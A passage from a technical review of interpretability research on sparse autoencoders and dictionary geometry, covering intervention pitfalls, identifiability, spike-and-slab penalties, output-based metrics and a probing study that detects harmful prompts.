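The results on random networks raise the broader objection that a dictionary trained on activations may describe patterns in the data that the model doesn't use. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and processes them independently, but every pair in its data lies on a curve. Its activations will then contain a curve too. A good dictionary will find that curve, even though it plays no part in the computation.

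Computation also leaves by-products in the activations. A layer might approximate x² by summing the outputs of ten ReLU neurons. As x changes, the ten activations vary in several directions. The next layer uses only the combination that approximates x², but the activations alone don't show which combination that is.

Description length can't determine which features a network uses. Suppose a network represents 100 colours and 100 shapes, each at a fixed strength, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. One dictionary could have 200 atoms, with one colour and one shape active at a time. Another could have 10,000 atoms, one for every combination. Naming the active atoms takes 14.3 bits with the first dictionary and 13.3 with the second. With 100 million activations in 768 dimensions, sending the larger dictionary takes about one more bit per activation than sending the smaller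 one, so the total description lengths are about equal. With a billion activations, the dictionary of combinations gives the shorter description, even though the network still reads colour and shape separately.

Researchers can test a feature by intervening on it, as Gupta and colleagues did with the weekday circle and Young did with memory writes. Interventions can rule out features that the model doesn't use, but researchers need another way to find the ones it does.

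Interventions can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that changing a subspace can have the expected effect on a model's behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation tracks a concept, but later layers read only the second, which is normally zero. The activation is (1, 0) when the concept is present and (−1, 0) when it is absent. Copying only the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from (−1, 0) into (1, 0) gives (0, −1). The output changes because the second coordinate is no longer zero, so the diagonal appears to carry the concept.

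A researcher can avoid this error by using a block that contains both coordinates and copying both from a real activation. The result is then (−1, 0), and the output correctly stays the same. Moving to an arbitrary point in the block could still produce (0, −1), which is a good reason to keep interventions close to real activations.

A dictionary can be useful without matching the model's own units. Someone who finds one latent for red squares and another for red circles has learned that the network represents red, and can combine the latents' effects to estimate the effect of red. Such latents may be enough to show what information is present, but they are less helpful for predicting what the network will do with a red triangle it has never seen, because that depends on whether it handles colour separately from shape.

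Researchers can also train dictionaries on more than the activations of one layer, as with transcoders and methods that use gradients or the model's final predictions. This should help but doesn't fully solve the problem. If a layer only rotates a curve that the model doesn't use, a transcoder can still divide the curve into pieces before and after the rotation. Researchers who take this approach also accept the objection's main point, that activations from one layer are not enough to identify the model's features.

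### Judging dictionaries by their usefulness

If nobody knows a model's true features, researchers can test whether a dictionary helps with a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a test in March 2025. They wanted to detect users with harmful intentions, including in prompts that contained jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safeguards. They expected a classifier based on a few SAE latents to handle unfamiliar prompts better, because it would rely on the relevant concepts and ignore accidental patterns.

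Researchers trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including jailbreaks the classifiers hadn't seen. Some test prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to find synonyms for words in a dangerous question. A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using one SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.

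The SAEs had been trained on general text, so Smith and colleagues trained them further on conversations. This closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. They couldn't tell whether the model lacks a single concept of harmful intent or has one that the SAE failed to learn.

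SAEs did help find a flaw in the data. Harmful and harmless prompts differed in incidental formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the researchers removed these differences before the main comparison. Removing them probably helped the linear probes too, which might otherwise have relied on the formatting. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods without SAEs could detect such flaws about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the same project, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness.

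Google DeepMind's team deprioritised basic SAE research after these and other negative results, though it kept SAEs as a tool for investigating unexplained behaviour. By December 2025, the change had become a general policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on measurable tasks that stand in for important safety problems. It recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when these fail.

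Comparing a dictionary with a linear probe is a sensible way to decide which tool to use, but it doesn't test whether the dictionary fits the model. A linear probe is trained on labels for a concept, so it should be hard to beat at detecting that concept. Dictionaries are more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as in Gurnee and colleagues' study of line breaks.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the pragmatic approach but warns that the more researchers optimise for a substitute task, the less well that task may represent the real goal. The probing results illustrate this risk. If the score improves only because a larger dictionary has more latents to search through, the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that researchers understand the model better.

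### What a better geometry could repair

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways an explanation can fail. Of these, a better geometry most directly addresses misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted form fits badly. Blocks can fix this for concepts that vary in several dimensions. They might also make better controls for some of the country latents, whose effects vary in a few dimensions, but that depends on what later layers do with them.

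Estimation error comes from too little data, unsuitable settings or chance differences between training runs. It can be severe even without any geometric mismatch. In the artificial data with 3,200 directions, the activations were sums of single directions, which matches the SAE assumption exactly, yet three of the four designs missed more than 90% of the directions. Changing the selection rule helped, though changing the shape of the atoms would not have.

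When several explanations fit equally well, the problem is called non-identifiability. Assuming a more restrictive geometry can rule out some of them, but it will also rule out the right one if the assumption is wrong. For the network with 100 colours and 100 shapes, requiring one atom from each group would produce the right dictionary, but a researcher would first have to know about the two groups, probably from studying how later layers use them.

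The remaining failure is that researchers measure one thing and claim another, such as when they use an interpretability score as evidence that a network learned a concept. A dictionary whose geometry fits the activations better can't fix this. It might even score higher on a network with random weights, so it would need the same controls as an SAE.

The failure to detect harmful intent could belong to more than one of these categories. If the SAE lost information because the concept occupies several dimensions, blocks might recover it. If the cause is that the concept is rare in the training text, more suitable data would help more. The partial improvement from training on conversations suggests that this is at least part of the explanation. If the model has no single representation of harmful intent, a classifier trained to detect it may remain the better tool, whatever shape the dictionary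 has.

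## What a general theory of choosing a geometry would need

Researchers currently choose a dictionary's shape by educated guess. For block-sparse featurizers, Fel and colleagues started from published examples of curved concepts, assumed that activations are sums of points from a few low-dimensional regions, and designed a dictionary to match that assumption. A general theory would let researchers predict the geometry of a network's activations from its architecture, data and training, then derive the dictionary from that prediction.

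A model's architecture determines some aspects of the geometry. For example, a recurrent model's update rule fixes the rank of each memory write, so the right shape for an atom is known before training starts. But the rule doesn't determine how a concept such as colour varies within the values the model writes.

### The circularity problem

Without a prediction of the geometry, researchers would look for it in the activations. Activations contain many concepts at once, and separating the concepts takes a featurizer. Fel and colleagues describe a featurizer as itself a hypothesis about how activations arise, so researchers need to know the geometry to choose the featurizer that would reveal it.

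*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups SAE latents and looks for groups whose activations fill a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent), with a possible hidden state at each corner and mixtures of states in between. But latents that cover different stretches of one continuous variable can also span a simplex, so the SAE itself may produce the simplex.

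One response is to alternate between fitting a dictionary and revising the assumption behind it. The regrouping method of Bhalla and colleagues could serve as a revision step. If 12 SAE atoms cover a plane, a researcher can fit a two-dimensional block and check whether it describes new activations in fewer bits. This can improve a dictionary, but it can also get stuck, because regrouping can't recover a concept the SAE missed.

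The check must also be one that a wrong geometry would fail. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that every optimal sparse dictionary must meet, and proposes them as a test of whether a dictionary still fits its data that takes little compute. For an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, none of 14 million pairs of latents broke the conditions on the kind of text used in training. Violations appeared on code, on French and German Wikipedia, and at other layers. The test can therefore detect when a dictionary is applied to unsuitable data. But passing it is only weak evidence that the original geometry was right, because training pushes a dictionary towards meeting the conditions whatever the activations look like.

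Alternation avoids circularity only if some of the evidence comes from outside the dictionary, which could come from interventions on the network or a prediction made from the data before fitting anything.

### Predicting geometry from data

The most complete prediction of this kind comes from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word a fixed vector based only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. The main eigenvectors of a matrix M determine these vectors. If words i and j occur together with probability Pᵢⱼ, and separately with probabilities Pᵢ and Pⱼ, then

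Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

This is positive for words that occur together more often than chance would produce.

For the months, Mᵢⱼ depends almost entirely on how far apart two months are. April and June are about as strongly associated as August and October. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, and on a cycle it forces the eigenvectors to be waves. A month at position x in the year, on a scale from −1 to 1, gets the coordinates

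aₙcos(πnx), aₙsin(πnx), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

The pair with n = 1 traces a circle, and the later pairs add ripples. If the association decays exponentially with distance, aₙ² is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), where a larger σ means the association decays more slowly.

If σ = 1, the association falls by a factor of about 2.7 over half a year. For a cycle with many evenly spaced values, the first pair then has 59% of the variance, the second 16% and the third 7%, so a block of two atoms would capture 59% of the variance and a block of six about 82%. A general theory would need many results like this for calculating a block size from a statistic of the text.

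Historical years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve. The theory also explains why a linear probe can read the year from that curve, since a few waves added together approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues found matching shapes in large language models.

The shapes are robust. When the researchers deleted every co-occurrence between two months from their Wikipedia statistics, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in order around a circle. Other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", carry the same information. The geometry seems to come from a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects a large part of the vocabulary.

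The proofs cover only word embeddings, where each word has one vector. When context in a language model makes it clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes more regular from layer to layer, which the theory can't explain. The theory doesn't cover hierarchies either. It predicts where the twelve months lie, but not whether the points between them mean anything. Gupta and colleagues' experiments suggest that the points between weekdays mostly don't.

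### Predicting geometry from a hidden process

A different line of work starts from the process that generates the text. Suppose a sequence repeats a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and a reader who joins at an unknown point sees a 1. This is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, so the next digit will be random with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. A second 1 would tell the reader where they are in the pattern, because two 1s in a row must be the fixed 1 followed by the random digit. The reader's belief at each step is a list of three probabilities, one for each position in the pattern, and can be drawn as a point in a triangle.

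In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer on a three-state process for which the possible beliefs about the current state form a fractal. They calculated the fractal in advance, then found it in a two-dimensional plane within the model's 64-dimensional activations. Shuffling which belief went with which input removed the match.

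*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) extended this to several processes running at once. The researchers combined five processes into a single stream of tokens, with nothing in a token to show which part came from which process. Beliefs about each process vary in two dimensions. Tracking the five separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. About 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the trained transformers, even though some of the models had room for all 242. Each process had its own subspace, at right angles to the others. When the researchers made the processes interact, so that separate tracking lost information, the models still learned to track them separately first.

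This is the closest yet to the full theory, because the data determined the number, size and arrangement of the blocks. But the transformers were small, and the researchers had written the processes themselves. Nobody has a comparable description of the process behind English, and it is still unknown whether language models represent beliefs about it in this way.

### Why the data are not enough

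The same data can lead to different geometries. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders on 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, like the months, and varied the number of dimensions available. With fewer than six dimensions, the features lay on a circle. With six to ten, they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12 they were all at right angles to each other.

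Prieto and colleagues show that overlap between features, which Elhage and colleagues treated as interference, can also be useful. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, a shared direction lets each help reconstruct the other.

Training settings matter because the two arrangements need weights of different sizes. Storing 10,000 words separately and filtering out the noise takes a total squared weight of about 10,000, while projecting them onto 1,000 shared dimensions takes about 1,000, so weight decay favours the shared dimensions. In autoencoders trained on Wikipedia text, words with related meanings clustered together at 200 dimensions but much less at 800. Adding weight decay at 800 dimensions made the clustering clear again.

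Even a complete description of what a network computes wouldn't determine its geometry. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and Braun, 2026) studies changes to a network's weights that leave its outputs exactly the same. For example, duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies preserves the outputs, but differences in that neuron's activity now count twice in the squared distance between activations. The paper also gives conditions under which extra rules for choosing among equivalent networks make the geometry unique.

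Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, points out that a model's behaviour fixes the distances between its output distributions, but its activations can undergo any invertible linear transformation without changing that behaviour, provided later layers undo it. Across ten transformer, state-space and recurrent models, the rankings of output distances had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations. Picozzi also trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network on pairs of synthetic languages. The output geometry changed with the language as expected, but barely changed with the architecture.

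This is weaker evidence against the importance of architecture than it may seem. Models that predict the same text equally well should have similar outputs even if their internal computations differ, and SAEs analyze internal activations.

Some assumptions about activations still hold after a linear transformation. A sum of a few directions remains a sum of a few directions, a block keeps its dimension, and a flat boundary stays flat. But angles and distances change, and a circle can become a long ellipse. A theory based on data and behaviour could therefore justify the choice of blocks more easily than it could justify requiring atoms to be nearly perpendicular or using distance as SpaDE does.

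### From an assumption to a penalty

Once researchers assume a geometry, they can use probability theory to derive the training objective. Fel and colleagues do this for blocks, using a spike-and-slab prior. Each block is off with probability 1 − p (the spike) and on with probability p. When a block is on, its coordinates are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R (the slab). The activation is the sum of the active blocks plus Gaussian noise with variance s².

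The most probable code is then the one with the lowest total cost:

1. The noise contributes ‖x − x̂‖²/2s², where x̂ is the reconstruction.
2. A block that is off contributes −ln(1 − p).
3. A block that is on contributes −ln(p/V), because its probability p is spread over a ball of volume V.

Switching a block on therefore adds ln(V(1 − p)/p). Multiplying everything by s² gives the objective

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = s² ln(V(1 − p)/p)

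If the noise variance and activation probability are both 0.01 and the ball is a disc of radius 1, the disc's area is 3.14 and λ = 0.01 × ln(3.14 × 99) ≈ 0.057. A block is worth using if it reduces the squared error by more than 2λ ≈ 0.115. If the blocks don't overlap, the featurizer ignores any point within 0.34 of the disc's centre, which is about 11% of the disc.

The value of λ depends on the radius, which nobody knows in advance. A radius of 10 raises λ to about 0.10, while a radius of 0.05 makes it slightly negative, which would reward the featurizer for activating blocks that explain nothing.

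The formula for λ is also inconsistent across units. Multiplying every activation by 10 changes the noise variance to 1 and the radius to 10. Squared errors grow 100-fold, so λ should rise to 5.7, but the formula gives 10.3. This happens because the formula compares a probability, for a block that is off, with a probability per unit of area, for a block at one exact position. Averaging over all positions in the block, instead of picking the most probable one, fixes this. For points well inside the disc, λ is then 0.085 in the original units and 8.5 in the new ones.

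Fel and colleagues also remark that λ grows with the number of dimensions, so each extra dimension in a block has to be justified. That holds for a large radius but not in general. A ball of radius 1 has its greatest volume in five dimensions, and in 16 dimensions its volume is only 0.24. With the same noise and probability, λ would be about 0.031, which gives a 16-dimensional block a smaller penalty than a two-dimensional one.

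The derivation also takes the dictionary as given, though in practice it must be learned during training. Other assumptions about positions within a block lead to other penalties. For example, a Gaussian adds a penalty on large coordinates, and a Laplace distribution on the block's norm gives the penalty used in the Group Lasso version. None of these priors describes a curve. If a concept lies on a circle, most of the disc is empty, so the prior matches only the plane that contains the concept.

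### What the activations can identify

The right penalty is not much use if several dictionaries fit equally well. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves the best-known result on this problem. If two or more independent factors produce a dataset, infinitely many other sets of factors, each a thorough mixture of the originals, produce exactly the same data.

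The simplest case is two independent factors with the same bell-shaped distribution. Rotating the axes by 45° gives two new factors that are also independent and have that same distribution, although each mixes the two originals equally. More data would not help distinguish the original pair from the rotated pair.

Hindupur and colleagues compare their argument against a universal SAE to this result, but the theorem shows only that recovering factors takes assumptions about both the method and the data, not that any particular assumption is wrong. Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure a method can exploit. Sparsity is one candidate. If each factor is usually zero, the data cluster along the original axes, and the turned axes would need two active factors for most points. The theorem also doesn't cover the spike-and-slab prior, because it requires factors with a probability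 density, and a factor that is exactly zero on most inputs doesn't have one.

In their experiments with more than 12,000 trained models, the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers couldn't pick out the good models without labels. Anyone who alternates between fitting and revising a dictionary could have the same problem.

Sparsity also requires that the atoms not overlap too much and that the encoder be expressive enough to find the right code, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Researchers know little about whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet the first condition, and the usual one-layer encoder may be too simple to meet the second.

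Dorrell's conditions show that sparse dictionary learning can fail to recover features that a network has. Suppose a network represents "dog" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for a labrador, so a labrador's activation is (1, 1). The L1 penalty on a labrador is 2 with one atom for each feature, but 1.41 with a single atom in the direction of (1, 1). The "labrador" feature never occurs without "dog", so merging them loses nothing, and the optimal dictionary has separate atoms for labradors and other dogs. With unlimited atoms, the same penalty gives every distinct direction in the data its own atom.

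This seems to conflict with Peng and colleagues' finding that large SAEs recover both broad and narrow features. The penalty may explain why. Dorrell studies the L1 penalty, which grows with all latent activity, while Peng and colleagues used TopK, which adds no penalty for a second active latent as long as the total stays within a fixed limit. Their broad features did best when the SAEs had plenty of active latents, which fits this explanation.

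For blocks, a method can identify at most the subspace, because the axes inside a block are arbitrary. Even the subspace is identifiable only if blocks are active separately often enough. Two planes that are always active together fill a four-dimensional space, which one can divide into two planes in infinitely many ways. In the 2026 experiment by Shai and colleagues, all five processes are present at every token, so a sparsity penalty couldn't separate them, even though the network represented each in its own subspace. Finding them from activations alone would require a different assumption, such as statistical independence.

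### Which distance to use

SAEs and block-sparse featurizers both minimise squared Euclidean error, which treats every direction in activation space alike, although the rest of the network does not. Zaher and colleagues distinguish this mismatch from the more familiar one between flat dictionaries and curved activations. Their experiments don't test whether Euclidean distance is the wrong measure of error, because all their measures of shape, including intrinsic dimension and curvature, are also Euclidean.

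Suppose an activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and the model is choosing between two tokens. The difference between the tokens' logits is 2h₁ + 0.2h₂, and both tokens currently have a probability of 0.5. One reconstruction is off by 0.1 in h₁, and another is off by 0.5 in h₂. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, so the first is much closer in Euclidean distance. But the first shifts the logit difference by 0.2, and the second shifts it by only 0.1. Measured by the squared change in the logit difference, the second reconstruction is four times better.

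The pullback Fisher–Rao metric makes this general. *FishBack* (2026), which uses the metric to steer models, gives the formula for a small change δ to an activation:

KL divergence ≈ ½δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

The KL divergence measures how much the model's predictions change. J describes how the logits respond to a change in the activation, and H describes how the probabilities respond to the logits. In the example, J is (2, 0.2) and H is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the two errors produce divergences of 0.005 and 0.00125. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) compares three such metrics on prompts and finds that only the one built from J and H is calibrated to the divergence between outputs.

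The approximation is accurate for small changes. In 99 measurements on 11 models, Picozzi found that the actual divergence was 0.95 to 1.22 times the predicted one. Picozzi also switched off single SAE latents in Pythia-410M, in 303 cases, and compared two ways of ranking them by their effect on the output. The metric's ranking had a correlation of 0.997 with the true ranking, compared with 0.896 for a ranking by how strongly each latent was active. The gain is modest because activation strength was already a fairly good guide.

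A distance based on outputs would help with two earlier problems. It stays the same when someone transforms the activations and adjusts later layers to compensate. It also gives zero length to a curve in the activations that has no effect on the output, so training a featurizer with this distance would not reward using atoms to represent that curve.

It is unknown whether a metric based on the network's outputs produces better dictionaries. Picozzi reports that a geometric correction raised the cosine similarity between an SAE's atoms and signals planted in real activations from 0.17 to 0.48. But that correction was based on how the SAE's own latents vary together, so the result doesn't test the output-based metric.

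Next-token predictions also leave out information that a model stores for later predictions. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on a process where many distinct beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the model's representations of them, while distances between next-token predictions explained only 31%. A featurizer that measured error by the next token alone could merge states that the model represents separately. Measuring the effect on several future tokens should reduce this problem but requires more compute.

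The metric also varies from one activation to another. If one of the two tokens in the example had a probability of 0.99, H would fall from 0.25 to about 0.01, and both errors would matter about 25 times less. A dictionary has one fixed set of atoms, so training would have to average over these differences somehow.

### Several geometries in one model

A single layer of Llama 3.1 8B contains lines, a circle, a helix and a curved surface, so a general theory would have to predict more than one geometry per layer. The spike-and-slab derivation extends to this case fairly easily, because each block can have its own size, probability and radius. With the same noise and a radius of 1 for both, λ is 0.029 for a one-dimensional concept present on 10% of inputs and 0.083 for a three-dimensional concept present on 0.1%. The three-dimensional concept therefore has to explain about three times as much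 before it is worth switching on. Current block-sparse featurizers give every block the same number of atoms.

Learning the sizes would be harder than writing down the penalty, because each new shape a dictionary can use adds another way to explain the same activations. If a dictionary may contain single atoms, planes and closed curves, then 12 atoms, one plane or one curve could each describe the months. We can rank these descriptions by their length in bits, but the shortest need not match the units that the network uses, as the example of 100 colours and 100 shapes showed.

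### Why there is no no-free-lunch theorem yet

No-free-lunch theorems in learning theory show that no method beats any other on average across all possible problems. The failures of SAEs might seem to follow from a similar result about geometries instead of problems.

The existing proofs show that particular encoders fail on particular layouts, but they don't rule out another encoder that succeeds on all of them. In the example with three clusters on a line, no half-line isolates the middle cluster, but an interval can isolate any of the three, so interval-shaped receptive fields are universal within that small family of layouts.

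A finite list of designs can't produce such a theorem on its own either. Someone could fit ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE to the same activations and keep whichever gives the shortest description. Recording the choice takes two bits, so the combined method's description is at most two bits longer than the shortest of the four. This takes more computing, and it may still pick the wrong features if description length is the wrong criterion, but neither is a limit on geometry.

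Averaging over all possible geometries wouldn't help either, because trained networks don't produce all of them. If the symmetries that Karkada and colleagues describe are typical, the geometries that occur may be a small and fairly regular subset.

A useful theorem would have to specify four things:

- The featurizers it covers, with a limit on their size or computation. Without one, an encoder with enough layers could have receptive fields of almost any shape.
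- The geometries it covers, restricted to ones that training can produce.
- What counts as success, including the distance used to measure error and which differences to ignore, such as a rotation inside a block.
- How much data the featurizer receives, and whether it has labels or can intervene on the network.

It would then have to prove that every featurizer in the class fails by some minimum margin on at least one of the geometries, and that another featurizer in the class succeeds on that geometry. Without the second proof, the problem might be too hard for all of them, and choosing a different dictionary wouldn't help.

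A theorem about model architectures would also require that the geometries that defeat a given featurizer come from networks with different architectures trained on the same data. The small GRUs that stored position as scale are a candidate, since no single ReLU latent can read their later symbols. But larger GRUs trained on the same task stored each position in its own subspace, so in that case state size affected the geometry even within a single architecture.
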